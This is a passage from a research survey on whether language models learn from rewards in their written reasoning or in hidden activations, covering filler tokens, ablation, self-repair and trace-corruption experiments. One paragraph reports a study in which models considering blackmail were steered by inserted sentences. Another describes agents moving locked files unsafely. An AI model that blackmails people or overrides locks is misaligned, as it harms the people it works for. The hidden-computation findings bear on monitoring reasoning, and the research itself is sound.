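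Scores also matter less in these tasks, because a model can often judge a program by reading it, and the record of a science task includes the environment's replies, which are also feedback. But in a bandit problem with meaningless names, only the rewards identify the best arm. In Harris and Slivkins's experiments, GPT-4 chose well from a fixed record of such rewards without reasoning, which copying alone cannot explain. Llama's better predictions with true rewards are further evidence that models use the rewards.

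Model size may explain some of the disagreement. Kwon and colleagues tested smaller commercial models and open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. Llama learned the two-choice game at 70 billion parameters but not at 8 billion.

Sensitivity to rewards doesn't show which algorithm a model uses either. Austin and colleagues found that models explored much more with negative rewards than with equivalent positive ones, and suggest that models expect rewards on a familiar scale. A Q-learner that starts every estimate at zero would behave similarly, because it would rate untried arms above those that had given negative rewards. The finding rests on few repetitions, so it doesn't favour either explanation.

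The evidence therefore supports some learning from rewards without a written trace. It does not show that a forward pass runs reinforcement learning whenever answers improve with scores in the prompt, because a model can get much of the same improvement by imitating its own attempts when those are already useful examples.

### What filler can add in theory

Researchers also use filler to study hidden computation, because any useful intermediate result has to be in the activations.

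*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that filler tokens such as dots can help in principle. They trained a four-layer transformer to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero, with each digit counted modulo 10. With dots before the answer, the network reached 100% accuracy. Without them it failed, even with five times as many training steps. The network can use each dot to add one pair of items and check whether a third completes the sum, so it can examine all the pairs at once.

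The network learned to use the dots only when its training data included both examples with dots and examples with written steps that divided the problem into independent pairs. It did not learn to use them when later written steps depended on earlier results, as they often do in human reasoning. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, commercial models of the time, did not benefit from filler on ordinary questions and mathematics.

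The theory explains why filler helps with some problems and not others. A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which are solvable by circuits whose size can grow with the input but whose depth stays fixed. Adding a polynomial number of dots makes the circuit larger but not deeper, so the transformer stays within TC⁰. A long enough written trace can take it beyond that class. Filler can still help with problems inside TC⁰, especially those that require checking many combinations, such as whether any *x*, *y* and *z* together satisfy a condition.

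Dots might therefore let a model that is running a learning algorithm compare many possible rules with its history at once, but they would not let it run a long series of updates in which each needs the result of the last. For example, adding dots would not add layers to the constructed network that performs one TD update per layer.

### Filler in large models without special training

Large models can now use filler without being trained to. Brauer and colleagues tested this in July 2026 on problems that require a model to recall facts and add them, find a letter in a name, or solve equations. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, July 2026) tested 13 models on multiplication and on arithmetic with five to seven nested operations. Both groups included worked examples with filler in the prompt. The last seven rows of the table are from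 Baherwani and colleagues.

| Model | Task | Accuracy without filler | Accuracy with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | Recall a number and add to it | 54% | 72% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Recall two numbers and add them | 21% | 24% |
| Kimi K2 | Recall two numbers and add them | 27% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Find a letter in a recalled name | 61% | 70% |
| Kimi K2 | Systems of equations | 18% | 36% |
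| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nested arithmetic | 45.8% | 57.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Four-digit multiplication | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Nested arithmetic | 51.0% | 61.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Nested arithmetic | 34.5% | 32.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Four-digit multiplication | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | Four-digit multiplication | 69.6% | 69.2% |
| GLM-5 | Four-digit multiplication | 42.2% | 39.2% |

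The effect depends on the combination of model, task and filler. For example, counting from 1 to 100 did not help Qwen3-235B with multiplication, but some other sequences did. The largest gain was from 61.7% to 91.7%, for Claude Opus 4.6 on nested arithmetic. This result is uncertain because the researchers could not insert the filler into that model's replies themselves, so the set of answers may be unrepresentative.

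Brauer and colleagues also used the logit lens to look for intermediate results in the activations, and found the first recalled number at the early dots and the second at later ones. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. In wrong answers, both numbers were usually present but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them. For the systems of equations, where the model has to calculate every intermediate value, a key value was among the top two decoded numbers in 82% of DeepSeek V3's correct answers.

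To test whether the model used these results, the researchers copied only the stored activations at the dots from a source question to another question. In the one-fact task, the source question's answer rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. For the systems of equations, copying the activations changed the model's answer in 35% of cases but produced the source question's answer in only 6%. The activations at the dots therefore carry information that affects the answer, though the model also uses the rest of the prompt.

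Better accuracy with filler tokens is not enough to show hidden reasoning. In a test without worked examples, Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler from attending to the question, and it still improved Qwen3-235B's multiplication. The model could not have used the filler tokens to work on the problem, so they must have helped in another way, perhaps by changing how the model distributed its attention. Some filler also lowered accuracy by changing the format of the reply. When the filler was a list of animals or colours, Qwen3.5-397B stopped giving short answers, and its accuracy on multiplication fell to nearly zero.

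All of these tasks involve arithmetic, recall or both. The question and the model's weights contain everything the model needs, and it gets no new evidence as it works. The results show that large models can do hidden computation, but not that they use it to learn from feedback. The file-locking experiment with dots comes closer to testing this, because the agent had to respond to new events. The dots changed almost nothing there, though those models were far smaller.

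## What a necessity test can and cannot show about where learning runs

When researchers remove a trace and adaptation falls, it is natural to conclude that the model was learning in the trace. When adaptation survives, it is natural to conclude that the model was learning in its activations. Both conclusions need premises that the removal does not establish by itself. The first argument, written out in full, runs as follows:

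1. The researchers removed the trace and left the event history intact.
2. The adaptation gain fell.
3. It fell because the model lost the content of the trace, and not because of some other change that came with the removal.
4. That content did the learning. It did not merely store a lesson or help the model apply one.
5. So the learning ran in the trace.

A well-run experiment establishes the first two premises. The third and fourth need controls.

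### Unfamiliar input

A model may do badly on a context with missing or replaced text simply because it saw nothing like it in training. In *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, the form of a deletion mattered as well as its size. Trae agent got stuck in loops in 67 runs when the software immediately deleted half of the tool output token by token, compared with eight when it deleted the output of whole turns instead. Token-level deletion may also destroy more useful information, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole difference.

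One control is to use replacement text that the model wrote itself. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) applies this to a model that makes navigation decisions from images. The study replaced the model's reasoning with one of the model's own traces, which stayed the same across scenes. This trace mentioned a right-turn exit sign and ended with the decision to turn right. Its style was familiar to the model, but its content would not fit most scenes. The trace also stated the decision, so the last line alone could have caused a change in action.

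*Thought Branches* sets a stricter standard, under which the model must be likely to write the new text at that point. The experimenters inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into the reasoning of models that were considering blackmail. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from other contexts barely changed how often the models blackmailed. Sentences resampled from the model at the same point had much larger effects and sometimes eliminated blackmail. Unfamiliar text can therefore hide a trace's influence as well as exaggerate it.

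Resampling is harder to use in a learning experiment. Once the history clearly shows that A moves the agent left, the model may never write the opposite, and the experimenter then has no naturally occurring false lesson to insert.

### Lost storage and lost application

Without its trace, a model may still work out a lesson but have nowhere to store it. An experimenter can test this by letting the model save a short note after each result, with no room for reasoning. If the notes restore the gain, the model mainly lacked storage, but if they don't, it may have needed the longer reasoning to work out the lesson.

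The model may also have learned the rule but be unable to apply it without writing out its reasoning. The control for this is to state the correct rule in the prompt and ask for an immediate action. If the model still fails, it has trouble applying the rule, as the file-locking agents did when they moved locked files despite having a correct table of the locks. If it succeeds, removing the trace must have affected an earlier step, such as finding or remembering the rule.

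These controls narrow premise 4 but do not prove it. A model that can apply a rule stated in plain words might still be unable to use the same rule when it exists only in its activations. In that case, the model would already have learned the rule, and writing it out would put it into a form the model could use.

### Garcia's test of the final answer line

Damaging a trace may also matter because it removes a stated answer. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, tested this with GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems whose reference solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Garcia introduced errors into one third of a finished solution, gave it to models, and asked for the answer.

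For Qwen 2.5-3B, errors in the first or middle third of the trace did not lower accuracy, while errors in the last third cut it from 97% to 21%. Most of this loss seems to depend on the answer line, so it is weak evidence that the last reasoning steps matter most. When Garcia removed only that line, errors in the last third lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points, from 96% to 92% (95% interval for the loss, 0.8 to 7.2 points).

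The pattern reversed on other problems, whose solutions do not restate the answer at the end. Errors in the first third cut the accuracy of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, from 80% to 3%, and errors in the last third had no clear effect.

Garcia also varied the reasoning and the answer line separately. The table shows how often the models gave the correct answer.

| Reasoning supplied | Answer line | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
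|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Correct | 95% | 98.7% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 4.7% |

Garcia concludes that the answer line matters far more than the reasoning. The first two rows exaggerate the difference, because a correct answer line brings accuracy so close to 100% that correct reasoning can add little. With a wrong answer line, correct reasoning raised accuracy by 38 points for the smaller model and 31 for the larger one.

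Larger models were less likely to follow a wrong answer line over correct steps. In matched runs, Qwen 2.5 did so in 59% of cases with 7 billion parameters, 6% with 14 billion and 1% with 32 billion. With a more emphatic ending, the 3-billion-parameter model followed the wrong line 63% of the time, and the 7-billion-parameter model got no answers right. Microsoft's Phi-4 also has 14 billion parameters but followed the wrong line in 30% of cases, so size is not the only influence.

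The position of the wrong answer mattered too. When Garcia moved it to a header before the question, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model followed it in only 2% of cases.

### Writing a trace and reading one back

The small models needed their steps when they wrote solutions themselves. Garcia stopped Qwen 2.5-3B after each step of its own solution and asked for the answer. The model was right 2% of the time after one step, 14% after two, 27% after three and 56% after the complete solution. Yet when it read its own correct solutions with a false last line added, it followed that line 69% of the time.

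A model can need to write a trace to reach an answer, yet make little use of the steps when it reads the finished text. Researchers can test whether the model has reached an answer yet by interrupting it as it writes, and can edit the finished trace to test how the model reads it.

The file-locking swaps are open to the same objection, because a finished trace usually specifies the next action. The swaps also used models in the size range where Garcia found strong effects. The objection may matter less for the largest current models, but Garcia tested no models above 32 billion parameters.

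Garcia proposes three controls for studies that corrupt reasoning:

- **A question-only baseline.** The model must do clearly better with the trace than with the question alone. Otherwise it may not be using the trace at all.
- **A format check.** The researchers record where the trace states the answer and repeat the test without that statement.
- **A sweep over all positions.** They damage the beginning, middle and end separately, since a single position cannot distinguish sensitivity to the answer from dependence on the reasoning.

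For an agent that learns, the baseline would be how well it answers from the same event history without a reasoning trace, measured early and late in learning. The sweep would separately damage the parts of the trace where the agent interprets the last result, revises the rule, and plans.

The format check is harder to apply to an agent's trace than to a mathematics solution. The answer line in a mathematics solution repeats a result that the steps have already reached, but "A is left" may be the only statement of what an agent has learned. The experimenter should therefore keep that statement and remove only a closing one such as "so I choose A".

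Removing a sentence can also cause problems. One replacement for the answer line made Qwen 2.5-7B put a minus sign in front of 94 of 100 answers. With a more neutral replacement, the model's accuracy on undamaged solutions still fell from 61% to 27%. Researchers therefore need to test the model on the shortened, error-free trace before they measure the effect of adding errors.

### Necessary and sufficient parts

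Part of a trace is necessary if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if the behaviour survives with that part alone. Truncation measures whether the opening of a trace is sufficient, as *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) points out, though it is often described as a necessity test. To test whether a step is necessary, an experimenter deletes that step and keeps the rest.

Even then, other steps may contain the same information. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that models could recover the right answer from the remaining steps after an important one was altered. In *Thought Branches*, models often wrote a deleted idea again later, so the experimenters resampled until it appeared nowhere in the trace. Some kinds of sentence, particularly plans, clearly mattered more than others only after this resampling.

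Inside a network, too, necessity and sufficiency do not always occur together. One test in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, recovered about 85% of answers by changing selected parts of the activations, but those parts were both necessary and sufficient in only 15% of examples.

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) pairs the two tests. After removing a set of internal features to see whether the answer becomes less likely, it keeps only those features and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. The same idea works for adaptation. An experimenter could take a trace from late in a run, give it to the model without the event history, and calculate

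recovery = (performance with the trace alone − early performance) / (late performance − early performance).

If the model normally improves from 50% to 80%, and the trace alone takes it to 74%, recovery is 0.8. The trace therefore contains most of what the model learned, in a form the model can use. Like a trace swap, this result does not show where the model learned it.

### Self-repair after ablation

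If the model still adapts without the trace, the result is also ambiguous. It shows that the model did not need the trace under the conditions of the test. To conclude that the model normally learns in its activations, we must assume that it learned the same way before the trace was removed, rather than switching to a second route afterward.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) warn that part of a network can be important even if ablating it has little effect. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed factual sentences, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with what it produced on other prompts. A later attention layer often increased its contribution, and some late layers that normally lower the score of the leading word lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes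 restored about 70% of the lost score.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing when they ablated individual attention heads in several model families on ordinary text. The repair was partial and varied greatly from one word to the next. Some of it was a side effect of normalisation, which rescales the activations by their overall size. Ablating a head usually reduces that size, so the rescaling enlarges what remains. By a rough estimate, this rescaling made up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution in many layers.

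They also warn that ablation can create activations that no real input would produce. An apparent backup system may be an accidental response to these activations.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a simpler explanation of self-repair on one task, judging whether a statement is true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed in a single fact. In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the total effect on the verdict.

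The researchers varied the signal in these neurons by a dose λ. At λ = +1 the neuron has its normal value, at −1 it has its value for the opposite statement, and at 0 it is halfway between the two. For most of the later parts of the network that they examined, the contribution to the verdict was close to a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ.

The term "own" is what the part contributes when λ is 0, and γ is a fixed number that measures the part's response to the neuron. If γ is negative, the part is a counterweight, which means it opposes the neuron's signal even in the intact model and opposes it less when the signal is weaker. The part follows the same rule after an ablation, even though it seems to step in. Of 81 parts, 68 responded reliably to the dose, and 52 of those were counterweights.

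This also explains why different kinds of ablation can disagree. If a neuron has the value 3 for a true statement and 1 for its false partner, its neutral value is 2. Setting the neuron to zero would then push it past its value for the false statement, to a dose of −2, rather than neutralise it.

The relationship was linear only for doses between −1 and +1. The researchers also chose the parts because their weights were linked to words for truth or falsity. In a separate test of a GPT-2 circuit that identifies names, seven of the ten attention heads they could test also behaved as counterweights. It is still unclear whether the account explains the much noisier repair that Rushing and Nanda found on ordinary text.

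### How far the comparison with text holds

Swapping a trace can also have a larger effect than removing it, because removal only takes away the trace's lesson, while a swap can supply the opposite one. In the file-locking pairs with a toggle, removing Qwen3-8B's reasoning added 13 unsafe moves, while swapping it added 35. A test that used only the swap would overstate how much the trace normally helps.

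A second route may already be active before anyone removes the trace. When Mouseli and Moayedi changed only the history in the pairs without a toggle, the action hardly ever changed, but the probability of moving the file did. The model was still using the history directly, and that influence could decide the action once the trace was gone.

The comparison does not hold when the model can respond over several steps. A counterweight responds within one forward pass, but an agent that loses its notes can do new work, reopening files and reasoning again, as the coding agents did. Text also has no natural equivalent of λ = 0. Traces cannot be interpolated as activations can, and replacing a trace with a blank, with a row of dots or with irrelevant reasoning is a different intervention each time.

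### Relearning and easy tasks

An agent can relearn a lesson from the event history after its reasoning trace is deleted. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* recommends comparing tasks solved, run length and how often agents run out of budget, all under the same turn limit. If the agent succeeds only by working longer, the deleted text had been saving it work. A stricter control requires the agent to act immediately, which prevents it from relearning the lesson in writing. The model can still relearn in its forward passes, which no limit on writing can prevent.

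The task may also be too easy to need a trace. For example, a model can probably compare three fixed rewards in a bandit problem in one forward pass. To find where one pass is no longer enough, researchers could increase the number of updates the task requires, each depending on the one before, while keeping the early score and the amount of text similar. If the gain without a trace disappears only on the harder versions, success on the easy one is weak evidence of how the model learns in general.

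For the hardest tasks, a theorem predicts the result of a necessity test. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) considers tasks that require a long series of dependent steps. On what it calls a maximally serial task, replacing the trace with any unrelated text caps a transformer's accuracy at a fixed ceiling, however the model was trained. Training can change what the model writes in its trace, but the model still needs the trace to exceed that ceiling.

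This is much stronger than a drop in accuracy in one experiment, but it applies to the whole task rather than the learning alone. An agent might learn a simple rule in its activations and then need a long written calculation to plan a route with it. Removing the trace would reduce its accuracy to the ceiling even though none of the learning had happened in the trace.

### What each hypothesis predicts

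The table compares four simple hypotheses about where a model learns:

- **A:** in its activations, directly from the event history.
- **C:** in its current reasoning, which works the lesson out again before each decision.
- **R:** in its retained reasoning, where saved notes build up the lesson over time.
- **D:** in all three places, any one of which is enough.

Each entry is the predicted adaptation gain between an early and a late point in the same saved history. "Full" means the same gain as in the intact model. The predictions assume that the model can apply a lesson without writing and does not relearn it by another route.

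| Operation | A | C | R | D | Cannot separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No current reasoning, notes kept | Full | None | Nearly full | Full | A, R and D |
| Current trace truncated, notes kept | Full | Reduced | Nearly full | Full | A, R and D |
| Earlier reasoning deleted, current reasoning kept | Full | Full | None | Full | A, C and D |
| All reasoning removed | Full | None | None | Full | A from D, C from R |
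| Filler in place of all reasoning | Full | None | None | Full | A from D, C from R |
| Paraphrase that keeps the meaning | Full | Full | Full | Full | Any of them |
| One step corrupted, then the model continues | Full | Full | Full | Full | Any of them |
| Current trace swapped, immediate action | Full | Below zero | Full | Uncertain | A from R |
| Notes swapped, current reasoning kept | Full | Full | Below zero | Uncertain | A from C |
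| Event history deleted, notes kept | None | None | Full | Full | A from C, R from D |

Under R, the gain without current reasoning is slightly less than full because the notes do not yet include the latest result. The swaps use a trace or notes that contain the opposite rule. The gain can then fall below zero because, late in the run, following that rule makes the model do worse than it did before it learned anything. The corruption row assumes that the model has room to recover, as the constructed network did.

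No single operation distinguishes all four hypotheses, but two together can narrow them down. If removing current reasoning eliminates the gain and deleting earlier reasoning does not, the result fits C. The opposite pattern fits R. If the gain survives each operation separately and the removal of all reasoning, A and D both remain possible.

A and D are difficult to tell apart. Deleting the event history but keeping the notes would produce different gains in the two cases, but a full gain shows only that the model can use its notes when it has nothing else. It may ignore them when the history is available. Swaps keep the history in place, but a model that learns in its activations might still follow a false instruction in the text, and its results would then look like C or D.

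C is also hard to separate from a fifth possibility, in which the model learns in its activations but has to write out reasoning before it can use the lesson. Removing all reasoning would eliminate the gain in both cases. Stating the rule in the prompt helps distinguish them only if the model can use a lesson in its activations as easily as one in words. R and C are hard to separate too, because a model that normally relies on notes may relearn the lesson by reasoning from the history once the notes are gone.

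### Three different claims

Studies of reasoning traces can support three claims, which need different evidence.

If swapping or editing the trace changes the model's next action, that is enough to show that the trace affects the action, provided the researchers also test whether the model is only following a stated answer. This does not show that the model is learning, because a model may follow a false plan in a task where it has nothing to learn.

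Showing that a model needs its reasoning trace to adapt requires a smaller adaptation gain without the trace, along with controls for storage, application and unfamiliar input. The result applies only to the trained model, task and conditions tested.

If the learning algorithm runs in the trace, the written text has to contain intermediate results, and each new result has to depend on earlier ones. This is true by construction in *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought*, because the network computes each written update from the previous update and the event history.

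An experimenter could look for the same dependence in a language model by giving it a bandit problem. Suppose the model writes that arm B has paid out in 6 of 10 pulls. The experimenter changes this to 2 of 10, and the next pull pays out. If the model then writes 3 of 11, it has updated the altered count. If it writes 7 of 11, it has recovered the true count from the event history or its activations. The experimenter would also have to check that the model's later choices follow the altered count, since the model could keep a written count but choose arms by another method.

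The third claim does not imply the second. A model that runs a learning algorithm in its trace could also perform similar updates within its layers, as in the softmax network that Xie and colleagues constructed. It would then keep its adaptation gain after losing the trace, even if it normally did all its learning there.
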